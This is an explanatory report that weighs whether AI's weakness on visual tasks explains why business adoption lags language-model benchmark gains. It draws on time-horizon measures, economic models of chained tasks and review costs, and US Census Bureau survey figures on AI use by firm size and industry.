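# Why language-model benchmark gains have outrun business use of AI, and how far visual work explains the gap

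## The claim and the terms it uses

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, including program code, in reply to an instruction. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Since early 2025, the leading models have improved very quickly on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Businesses have adopted them unevenly, and most have seen no effect on profit so far. One proposed explanation is that much paid work depends on visual information, such as drawings, charts, scanned forms, software screens and physical places, which models still interpret too poorly to do that work.

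Several measures show how quickly models have improved on tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one score per model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. The previous record was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch had estimated in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain equals about four months of progress at that rate. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, the best model answered 8% correctly in early 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools. The length of software task that a model can complete half the time rose from about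 an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026.

Estimates of business use depend heavily on who runs the survey and which firms they ask. In official surveys at the low end, under a fifth of firms use AI, while 88% of organisations in a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey used it in at least one part of the business. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) point out in *EnterpriseVal* that only 39% in that survey credited AI with any effect on operating profit.

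### What a benchmark score can tell a business

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. The score is usually the share of tasks a model gets right. Since the tasks are the same for every model, a higher score is decent evidence that a model is better at what those tasks require.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units, as a thermometer does. A small increase in score can accompany a huge change in what a model can do, or almost none. A rise from 8% to 74% on an exam doesn't mean a model has become nine times as useful in an office, and the right multiple can't be calculated from the two percentages. Epoch's index has the same limit, though it supports careful statements about rank. For example, Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude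 Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

Test designers also want a benchmark that any organisation can run, so they leave out anything specific to one firm. Ali and colleagues, who work in banking, consulting and chip-making, think this is why firms can settle so few deployment decisions using benchmark scores. For example, whether a credit analyst can rely on a repayment analysis drafted by a model depends on the bank's own documents, its credit policy, its citation habits and how much time its reviewers have.

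*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result at Epoch AI, which gave six models real tasks from its staff's work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

### Time horizons

In March 2025, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced a measure called the time horizon, which is expressed in human working time and is easier to grasp than a test score. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

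METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable timing, it falls back on expert estimates or on times from quality checks. Then the model attempts each task six times as an agent, meaning that it works through many steps with tools, such as a file system, a browser or a program. Finally METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve linking human time to the model's chance of success. With t for the human time and h for the horizon, the fitted chance is

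p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives one half. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the value of t at which p reaches 0.8, and this is always shorter than h.

"Half the time" is an average across tasks, and success rates vary from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

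Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of March 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes (95% interval 32 to 106) on the task set that METR (2026) released in January. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. Over 2019 to 2025 as a whole, the doubling time was about seven months.

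The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their levels. Long tasks are expensive to time, and in the January set METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon on that set was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, advised against taking the number literally. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty about human times through to the results and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were wrong by as much as people's times differ from one another.

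Multiplying task length by a given factor does not raise difficulty by a fixed amount, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

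A 27-hour horizon is quite different from 27 hours of an employee's work. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelance contractor, who lacks the background of a colleague on the project. Its tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, and agents did worse on messier ones. The November update added tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. But models have improved at this too, from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to borderline above it for newer ones such as Opus 5.5.

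The gap between benchmark results and performance at work can be very large even when the work isn't visual. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's in-house horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam inferred the benchmark-based horizons from Epoch index scores, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but the gap would still be large after allowing for considerable error. Research at an AI company consists largely of code and text, so if models fall that far short there, weak visual ability cannot explain the whole gap.

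### Trying, using, deploying, profiting

"Using AI" can mean very different things, even within one firm. In an office that manages rented flats, an employee who pastes a tenant's complaint into a chatbot and asks for a polite reply is trying AI, perhaps on a private account that the employer doesn't know about. For survey purposes, the firm uses AI if the person who fills in the questionnaire says it does, and that depends on how the question is worded. Deployment, a more demanding term, means that AI does part of the firm's regular work. In this office, a model would routinely sort every complaint by urgency and draft the repair order, after any trial had ended.

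An adoption rate is the share of firms, or of workers, that report or show any use of AI in a stated period. A rate for firms therefore counts a firm where one employee uses a chatbot, if anyone reports it, the same as a firm that has rebuilt its complaints desk around AI. The rate also depends on whether firms are weighted by size. Suppose a town has ten firms, one with 910 employees and nine with 10 each, and only the largest uses AI. The adoption rate is 10%, but the employment-weighted rate, which counts each firm in proportion to its number of employees, is 91%.

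Regular work also requires consistency, which a single test run does not show. Ali and colleagues cite a benchmark on which agents that succeed on 60% of tasks in one attempt may succeed on only 25% in all eight of eight attempts. An employee trying out a chatbot can ignore a bad answer and ask again, but nobody is there to do that when a complaints desk runs unattended.

A measured return is a change in hours, errors or money that someone can find once AI is in place. The hours have to include the time people spend checking the AI's work. Ali and colleagues define the saving as one minus the ratio of AI time to manual time, where AI time is generation plus review. In their pilot at a global bank, the analysts' effort on each procedure document fell from an estimated 27.4 hours to 2.9. But the 27.4 hours is only an estimate, and by the paper's own rules a firm needs timed work on matched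 tasks before it can claim a value. Many firms that report no return may never have timed the work without AI.

### Visual work

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. Most leading models now do this. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, accepts text and images and replies in text, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Because these models already accept images, the visual explanation has to be that they read images less well than text. That shortfall may be shrinking, since Anthropic lists vision among the areas where its November model improved.

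A task is visually grounded if its correct result depends on information in an image, layout, screen or scene that is lost when only the text remains. Suppose a property manager needs the floor area of each room from a scanned floor plan with handwritten dimensions. Typing out the writing on the plan would give a list of numbers, such as 3.60, 4.20 and 2.85, but not which wall each one measures or where one room ends and the next begins. Finding the notice period in a plain-text contract is not visually grounded, because the text contains all the information needed.

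File format doesn't reliably distinguish text tasks from visual ones. Reading a scanned copy of a typed contract is still a text task once software has transcribed it correctly. But if someone has struck out a clause by pen, the task is visual, because a plain transcript would include the clause as if it had not been deleted.

A model can make two kinds of mistake on the floor plan. If it misreads a handwritten 3.60 as 3.80, or assigns the number to the wrong wall, it has made a perception error, meaning that it has misread what the image shows. If it reads every dimension correctly but doesn't subtract the stairwell, it has made a reasoning error, which better perception would not fix. Both kinds of mistake can occur at every step of computer use, which means operating software as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing.

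The headline benchmark trends are little guide to how well models do visual work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* traces the recent speed-up to measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models on them intensively. A floor plan usually comes without a set of correct answers for checking a model's reading of it.

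### The claim in four links

The visual explanation is a chain, and each link can fail separately:

1. Businesses use AI less than its abilities would lead one to expect.
2. A large part of paid work is visually grounded.
3. Models do visually grounded work worse than comparable work in text.
4. That weakness holds back deployment more than other obstacles do.

Judging whether business use really lags takes surveys and usage records, along with an estimate of how fast new technologies normally spread. The amount of visual work is harder to measure. Researchers often start from exposure, a rating of how far AI could in principle help with or do a task, whether or not anyone uses it that way. But a task with high exposure can still depend on a drawing, so the rating alone doesn't show how much work is visual.

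Testers can check whether models do worse at visual work by giving them the same task twice, once with the facts in a picture and once with the same facts in text. They can also test models on whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark built from paid freelance projects, measures the automation rate, which is the share of projects where judges consider the AI's work at least as good as the paid professional's. Low automation rates alone would not establish a visual weakness, because projects fail for many reasons.

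The comparison with other obstacles is the hardest part. It requires identifying the binding constraint, the obstacle whose removal would raise use the most while the others stay in place. If models learned overnight to read floor plans as well as a surveyor does, the office that manages flats might deploy one the next month. Or it might not, because its insurer wants a person to sign off every measurement, or because nobody has time to connect the model to a twenty-year-old database. In that case, the model's difficulty with floor plans was a real obstacle but not the binding constraint.

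Other explanations compete with this one. Organisations may be slow to adopt any new technology, because they have to rearrange jobs, software and responsibilities before a capable tool is of much use. Benchmark scores may overstate how ready models are for paid work of any kind. Or adoption may already be fast, and the official figures may be low because the surveys use narrow questions and include many very small firms. In that case, there would be much less of a gap to explain.

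## Economic models: how capable AI can go unused

A firm can have sound economic reasons for not using a capable AI model. The model may do nine-tenths of a job well and fail at the rest. Checking its work may take people as long as doing the work themselves. Setting it up may cost more than it saves, or the firm may have to reorganise before it gains anything. Economists have modelled all these situations, and the AI's poor vision matters much more in some than in others.

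### One weak step

Suppose the office that manages rented flats wants AI to handle damage claims from start to finish. Each claim takes ten steps. Nine involve only text, such as finding the repair clause in the lease, looking up earlier complaints and drafting the order to the plumber. For the remaining step, the model has to work out from a photograph which pipe is leaking. If a claim succeeds only when every step is right, and an error in one step makes errors elsewhere no more or less likely, the chance of success is the product of the ten success rates:

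P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₀

Suppose the model gets each text step right 99% of the time and the photograph step right 60% of the time. Then P = 0.99⁹ × 0.60, or about 55%. Cutting text errors to a tenth, so that each text step succeeds 99.9% of the time, raises P only to about 59%. If the photograph step improves to 95% instead, and the text steps stay at 99%, P is about 87%. These rates are made up, and real ones can come only from controlled tests of perception. But in the same way, a large gain on text benchmarks could make almost no difference to an office whose jobs include one step that the model often gets wrong.

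Economists call this an O-ring model, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Michael Kremer introduced the model in 1993. He argued that when every step has to go well, workers who make slightly fewer errors per step produce far more overall, as the Substack author aleximas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to AI. In its model, automating one task changes the return to automating the others, so a firm may adopt AI for a whole bundle of tasks at once or for none, even while the technology improves smoothly.

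Long jobs can fail even when they involve no visual work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that if each step has a 99% chance of success, the chance of getting every step right falls below half at 69 steps. *GraphFlow* (2026) uses a measured success rate of 97.08% for single calls between systems in a clinical workflow, which would give about 86% over five calls and 74% over ten.

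Errors in real work are rarely independent, though. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a two-step example in which each step succeeds half the time. Multiplying the rates gives a quarter, but the true rate is one half if both steps succeed in the same cases, and zero if each succeeds exactly when the other fails. The possible range is much narrower for the damage claim. A job can't succeed more often than its weakest step, so at most 60% of claims succeed. The ten failure rates add up to 49%, so at least 51% of claims succeed, even if no two errors fall on the same claim. Correlation can therefore move the result by only a few points either way.

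When a task has many fairly reliable steps, its success rate depends heavily on how correlated those steps' outcomes are. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on workflows in which an agent sends requests to other programs. Chains of 20 subtasks passed 33 percentage points more often than the product of the subtask pass rates would predict. Some of that gap may come from the grading, because a chain can pass even if some of its subtasks are wrong. Excluding chains that no model passed, 77% of failing runs put the system into the correct final state but didn't return the answer properly, for example by burying a number in prose. Returning the answer is therefore another weak step that doesn't involve vision.

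Success rates measured on single steps can also overstate how well a model will do in a long task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, ran four experiments on two open models and asked them for a given number of steps or twice as many. In each experiment, the models did worse on the same opening steps when the task was longer. Much of the drop came from the longer lists they had to read in the prompt. A model that reads 60% of photographs correctly in a test might do worse in the middle of a long claim file.

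The same difficulty affects attempts to explain time horizons. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human, which would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that plotting success rates against task length can't establish whether it does, because the same curve could come from tasks that differ in difficulty.

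If a person who is right 99% of the time takes over the weak step of looking at the photograph, the claim succeeds about 90% of the time, with no improvement in the model. Gans and Goldfarb also describe a "focus effect". A worker who divides a 40-hour week equally among ten tasks has four hours for each, and if AI takes over nine of them, all 40 hours can go to the tenth. Output can then rise even if AI does its nine tasks slightly worse than the worker did. A weak visual step is therefore a good explanation of why a firm hasn't automated a whole job, but a poor explanation of why it uses no AI.

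Splitting up the work also has drawbacks, which depend on where AI's weak steps come in the job. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a job as a sequence of steps. A worker can do a step by hand or give AI a run of consecutive steps, called a chain, and check only the final output. If each check takes time t and the worker reruns the chain until it succeeds, the expected total checking time is t divided by the product of the steps' success rates.

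One of their examples has four steps, with times treated here as minutes. AI is fairly good at two of the steps, which each take 8 minutes by hand or 6 minutes to prompt and check, and it succeeds 70% of the time. It is bad at the other two, which each take 6 minutes by hand or 3.5 minutes to prompt and check, and it succeeds 30% of the time. If good and bad steps alternate, the fastest plan is to do all four by hand, which takes 28 minutes. If the two good steps are next to each other, a single check covers both, and doing them with AI takes about 12 minutes in total instead of 16 by hand.

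The visual explanation may therefore also apply to work that isn't visual. If a surveyor has to look at a drawing every few minutes, a model that can't read drawings may be of little use for the writing in between. In records of what people use Claude for, Demirer and colleagues found two patterns that fit their economic model. AI does a step more often when it also does the neighbouring steps, and it does a smaller share of the work when the suitable steps are scattered. Their data on the order of steps came partly from documented business processes and partly from a language model's guesses, but the results were similar for both.

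Chaining can also have the opposite effect, so that AI is used for a step it usually fails. In another of their examples, AI succeeds at the middle step only 30% of the time, and a person could do that step in 6 minutes. The fastest plan still gives the step to AI, because handing it to a person would break up a chain that saves much more time. The three steps take 15.6 minutes, compared with 35.4 if each were assigned separately to whichever was faster, AI or a person. But the plan works only if the worker can recognise a bad result quickly, and an error in a repair order based on a misread photograph may go unnoticed until the plumber arrives.

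Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply similar reasoning to whole economies. They assume that doing more of one task does little to make up for doing less of another. The scarcest task, which they call a weak link, then limits total output even if output of every other task is unlimited. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth in their simulation reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise expects large gains only once the vast majority of weak links are gone. Seeing could be one of these links, but so could negotiating, lifting things or deciding what to work on.

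### The cost of checking

Now suppose that a person reviews everything the model produces and redoes whatever is wrong. With p for the model's success rate, AI saves money if

AI cost + review cost + (1 − p) × human cost < human cost

which simplifies to

p > (AI cost + review cost) / human cost.

If a task costs $100 to do by hand, and each AI attempt costs $5 plus $30 for review, the firm breaks even when the AI succeeds 35% of the time. At that rate, the firm spends $35 on each attempt and an average of $65 redoing failures by hand, for the same total of $100.

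At these costs, the damage claim's 55% success rate is already above break-even. The expected cost is about $80. Better text steps would lower it to about $76, and better reading of photographs to about $48. Poor vision raises the cost, but AI is still worth using unless checking is also expensive. If somebody has to visit the flat to see whether the model picked the right pipe, review might cost $60, and the break-even rate rises to 65%. The claim then costs about $110 with AI and $100 without. I expect this to be common with visual work, since a reviewer often has to look at the drawing or the site again.

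Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) made this calculation with real averages from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. The 220 tasks they analysed cost an average of $361 each to do by hand and $86 to review, so the break-even rate was about 24%. GPT-4o, an older model, beat the human professional's work only 12.5% of the time, and using it would have raised costs by about 11%. GPT-5 won 39% of the time and would have cut costs by about 15%, although it was 474 times cheaper than the professionals before counting any review or repair.

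Retrying changes the size of the saving but not the break-even success rate. If attempts are independent and the reviewer keeps asking until the result is right, the $100 task costs $35/p on average, where p is the success rate of each attempt. That is below $100 whenever p is above 35%. At a 55% success rate, the average cost is about $64, compared with $80 for trying once and then doing the work by hand if the attempt fails. But a model that misreads a photograph may well misread it the same way every time, in which case each retry adds $35 without correcting the error.

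Review also limits how much time even a perfect model could save. The GDPval tasks took an average of 404 minutes to do by hand and 109 minutes to review. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that review time caps the speed-up from GPT-5 at 3.6 times. Newer models can't raise that cap much unless people can check their work faster or stop checking it.

The break-even formula leaves out mistakes that the reviewer misses. Suppose the office's reviewer catches nine out of ten bad claims, and each one missed costs $500 to fix. The expected cost at a 55% success rate then rises from $80 to about $98, which wipes out almost all of the saving. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates omit catastrophic mistakes, which made up roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures. The estimates also omit the time people spend reviewing one another's work, which makes AI look worse than it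 should.

In Lijo's model, checking a language model's drafts is worthwhile as long as its error rate is above κ/(c − R). Here κ is the average number of minutes a reviewer who keeps looking takes to find an existing error, R is the number of minutes it takes to fix the error at that point, and c is the number of minutes it takes to deal with an error that slips through. With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. To be 95% confident that a language model's error rate is below this threshold, a firm would need to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

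This helps explain why better models may change less than their scores suggest. While the error rate is above the threshold, each tenfold fall saves the same amount of checking time, about 11.5 minutes in this example. Once the error rate falls below the threshold, checking can stop. Benchmarks rarely show whether a model is that reliable. In 2025, Epoch AI roughly extrapolated that a model that completed one-hour software tasks half the time would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of under a minute.

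When AI output takes a lot of effort to check, people don't always use it less, because the person who chooses to use AI may not bear the consequences of its mistakes. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to delegate a task to AI and how carefully to check the result. In the model, a tiny difference in the worker's ability to spot errors can change the best choice from doing everything by hand to delegating everything. Some workers who are bad at spotting errors rationally delegate too much, and their employer gets worse work. A business could then use AI heavily and still get a poor return on it.

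### Fixed costs and custom vision systems

Some costs of AI don't depend on how often a firm uses it. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) studied these costs for computer vision, software that classifies images or picks out objects in them. From a US government database of occupations, they identified 420 tasks that the software might take over, such as inspecting products for damage. They then surveyed people who knew the tasks to learn how accurate the software would need to be, estimated what a system that accurate would cost, and compared that with the wages the system would save.

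Svanberg and colleagues' introductory example is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking the quality of ingredients makes up about 6% of a baker's duties, so a system that did all the checking would save roughly $14,000 a year. They put the engineering cost of a custom system at $1.765 million, plus $242,840 a year for maintenance, so the bakery would lose money by buying one even if it worked perfectly.

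Across US businesses outside farming, 36% of jobs included at least one task that computer vision might do, but only 8% included one that the firm would save money by automating. Measured by wages, automation was financially worthwhile for 23% of the work that computer vision might do. The engineering costs came from a single case study, which was about forecasting rather than vision. Still, changing the cost assumptions one at a time never raised the 23% share above 33%.

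Scale made much more difference. If one system could do a given task for the entire country, automation would be worthwhile for 88% of the exposed wages. A general vision-language model that anyone can rent comes close to this. The baker can photograph a sack of flour and ask whether it looks spoiled, without paying anyone to collect training images or build a model. General models have removed most of the fixed cost of automating occasional tasks like this one, provided they are accurate enough.

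A general model probably leaves much of the cost of automating regular, unattended work in place, because somebody still has to install cameras, connect the model to the firm's other software, test it and keep it running. Svanberg and colleagues modeled a "bare-bones" case with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, in which a system cost $165,000 to build and $122,840 a year to maintain. Automation was still worthwhile for only 49% of the exposed wages. At their discount rate, the bakery would spend about $720,000 over five years to save about $65,000 in wages. This case is a reasonable guide to what happens when a general model replaces the custom one but each firm still needs its own engineers. If vendors spread the engineering over many customers, the share of wages worth automating could be much higher.

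Svanberg and colleagues doubted that general models would replace specialised ones, partly because they expected progress in general models to slow. That looks too pessimistic after the gains of 2025 and 2026. Their other reason was that many firms' images are private. They describe a manufacturer that wanted to identify its own parts from customers' photographs of broken ones, and no outside developer would have had the pictures to train on. A firm can now include reference pictures with its request, which makes this less of an obstacle, but matching a photograph against thousands of similar-looking parts would still be hard. The 23% figure is best read as an estimate for custom systems in 2024, and it is probably too low for general models today.

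### The productivity J-curve

A firm that has solved all these problems may still see no gain for years. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed the productivity J-curve to explain why. A broadly useful technology such as electricity or computing pays off only after firms have redesigned their work around it. The redesign takes time and money, but most of what it produces, such as new procedures and trained staff, never appears as an asset in the accounts.

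Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. It takes five of them off production for a year to redesign the work around AI. Output falls to 95 units with the same payroll, so measured productivity drops by 5%, because the statistics don't count the redesign as an investment. The next year, all 100 workers return to production and make 110 units. Measured productivity jumps, partly as a return on that uncounted investment. On a graph, the dip and later climb look roughly like a J.

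Email is an example of what such an investment might involve. Epoch AI asked why people still write their own emails when models can write good ones in seconds. A model often lacks information about the person's schedule, what they discussed last week or whether they want a job on offer. Giving it access to a calendar is easy, but recording conversations across a company so that it can use them raises problems of privacy, security and etiquette that better vision would not solve.

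Demirer and colleagues get a similar pattern from their chains of steps. In a two-step example, they gradually raise the quality of AI, measured as its success rate on the easier step. Below 50%, the firm doesn't use AI. Between 50% and about 92%, it uses AI for the easier step only, and further improvements bring smaller and smaller savings. Above about 92%, it uses AI for both steps, and the savings start to grow faster again. Their version has no initial dip, because they assume reorganising is free, but it shows how steady progress in AI could produce long periods in which little changes at work.

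The J-curve explains low returns better than low adoption. A firm in the dip already uses AI and would say so in a survey, while reporting no effect on productivity. The idea is also too easy to invoke, since any disappointing technology could be in the dip. To support it, researchers would need to find firms spending heavily on reorganisation, and the earliest of them pulling ahead.

### Which industries should adopt first

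If AI's weakness at visual steps is the main obstacle, its use should spread first in work that is entirely text, such as programming, customer correspondence and drafting contracts. It should spread more slowly in construction, manufacturing and property management, and in office jobs where people often have to look at drawings or scans. Firms in these industries might still use AI for their letters and reports, so the gap between text work and visual work should be larger for whole jobs than for occasional use.

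If checking is the main obstacle, AI adoption should be fastest in industries where people can verify a result much faster than they can produce it, such as software, where programmers can run automatic tests. Adoption should be slower in medicine, law and structural engineering, whether the work is visual or not, because mistakes can have serious consequences and only a skilled person can find them.

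Fixed costs favour large firms and industries where many people do the same task. Small builders, shops and bakeries should therefore adopt AI last, though cheap general models should narrow the gap for tasks that need no special set-up. aleximas adds that a firm gains most from automating the last remaining task in a job, because only then can it save the whole salary, so jobs with few tasks, such as long-haul trucking and warehouse work, are more at risk than consulting. Trucking and warehouse work depend heavily on vision, so this prediction is nearly the opposite of the one based on AI's weakness at visual steps.

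The J-curve suggests that firms that already keep records and run processes digitally would adopt AI sooner, since they have less to reorganise. Jones and Tonetti assume that firms automate tasks with high labour costs first, so well-paid fields such as finance would automate earlier.

Almost all of these accounts predict that software companies will be among the first to adopt AI, so their early adoption does little to show which account is right. Legal and tax advice is a better test, because it is nearly all text but expensive to check. If adoption there is as slow as in building design, poor vision can't be the main reason for slow adoption. Factory inspection is visual, but it is repetitive, and large plants do a lot of it. Rapid adoption there would suggest that scale can outweigh the difficulty of visual work. However, many factories use specialised vision systems, and adoption of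 those would be weak evidence about general models.

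## Surveys of firms: how many use AI, and in which industries

The US Census Bureau estimates that a quarter of American firms used AI in the second half of October 2026, up from 17% a year earlier. Surveys of executives and managers over roughly the same year put the share of firms at 69% and 89%. If the Bureau's figure is right, most firms have yet to start using AI, and AI's poor vision might be one reason. The higher figures would mean that most firms have already started, in which case the question is why so few of them see any effect.

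### How the Census Bureau counts

The Bureau's figures come from its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers businesses with at least one employee, outside farming and government. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the Bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million businesses each year and splits it into six groups. Every two weeks it invites a different group to answer, so each business is invited every 12 weeks.

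The Census Bureau's survey is voluntary, and about one business in ten responds. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses about 117,000 replies to extra questions on AI, which ran from November 2025 to February 2026. The Bureau weights replies to keep states, industries and three broad size classes in proportion, but the weights can't correct for interest in the subject. If owners who use AI are more willing to fill in online forms, the published rate of AI use is too high. The Bureau has no direct measure of such errors.

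The measured rate of AI use has depended heavily on the wording of the question. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The Bureau then asked about use "in any of its business functions", and the rate jumped to about 18%. A bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could correctly have answered no to the first question and yes to the second.

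Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, measured the jump in five large industries. The smallest relative jump was in professional services, where the rate rose by 10.6 percentage points, or 47%. In manufacturing it rose by 7.5 points, or 159%, which implies a rise from about 5% to about 12%. A few weeks of real growth can explain only a little of that. Probably more than half of the manufacturers that use AI use it for office work and not for production.

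The Bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026 because of an executive order. Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The new examples include computer vision for quality control. The new name seems to have made little difference to the national rate, which was 24.6% in the last survey before the change and 24.2% in the first one after it.

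### Growth since late 2025

The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the Bureau's results by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives later rates of 21.7% in late June, 24.6% in early October and 25.0% in the two weeks to 1 November. The rate fell from 18.9% to 17.5% between two surveys early in the year and was back at 18.9% a month later, so single surveys can mislead, but the rise over the whole year is much too large to be noise of that sort.

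Firms have also become better at predicting their own use of AI. TechInformed describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compares what firms expected with what they reported six months later. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Use has since grown slightly faster than firms expected. In the surveys up to early May, no more than 23% expected to use AI within six months.

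### Large firms and small ones

Willison averaged six successive surveys, up to early October 2026, for each size of firm:

| Employees | 1–4 | 5–9 | 10–19 | 20–49 | 50–99 | 100–249 | 250 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firms using AI | 23.3% | 21.1% | 22.1% | 23.8% | 27.9% | 33.5% | 40.7% |

The largest firms are much more likely to use AI, as we would expect if AI has fixed costs that they can spread over more work. Size alone could also produce some of this pattern, because a firm with 1,000 employees is more likely to have at least one who uses a chatbot. But firms of three people are slightly more likely to use AI than firms of eight, which fits the idea that cheap general models have removed much of the fixed cost for simple tasks.

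Firm size also explains why the Bureau's researchers publish two different rates for the same months. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI from November 2025 to January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. According to Allen, firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of workers. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of firms and employ 27% of workers.

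Applying those employment shares to the October 2026 rates gives an employment-weighted rate of about 34%. The real rate is probably higher, because this calculation treats a firm with 300 employees and one with 300,000 as equally likely to use AI. In information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% of very large firms already used it last winter.

### Industries

Differences between industries are even larger. The table below compares the share of firms that use AI with the share of workers who say they use generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, for their job. Allen took the worker rates from the Real-Time Population Survey, which surveys individuals. Most of the firm rates also come from Allen, but those for health care, manufacturing, construction and transportation come from the Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*, and the retail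 rate comes from the Census Bureau.

| Industry | Firms using AI, late 2025 to spring 2026 | Workers using generative AI, November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information (software, publishing, telecoms) | 37% | 70% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 33% | 62% |
| Finance and insurance | 30% | 63% |
| Real estate, rental and leasing | 24% | 58% |
| Health care and social assistance | about 20% | – |
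| Retail | about 14% | – |
| Wholesale | 13% | 48% |
| Manufacturing | about 12% | about 40% |
| Accommodation and food | 8% | 21% |
| Construction | under 10% | – |
| Transportation | under 10% | – |

The worker rate for manufacturing is calculated from Allen's growth figures. It rose by 14.5 points in a year, the fastest growth among the five large industries in Allen's comparison.

AI use has since risen in several industries. By the spring, it had reached 39.7% of firms in information and 33.9% in finance. In health care it was 27.6% in early October, three points above the national rate, but it fell to about 25% in the two surveys after the change of name.

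Firms that operate in more than one industry count only in the national rate. The industry rates therefore exclude many of the largest companies, including any manufacturer that also runs its own shops, and the rates for manufacturing and retail mostly cover smaller, simpler businesses. This may partly explain why 40% of manufacturing workers use generative AI but only 12% of manufacturing firms do.

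### What firms use AI for

Bonney and colleagues found that firms used AI mostly in office functions. Among firms that used it, 52% did so in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT. Distribution, production and sourcing were the least common functions. Only 18% of firms used AI, so about 9% of all firms used it in sales and marketing, the most common function.

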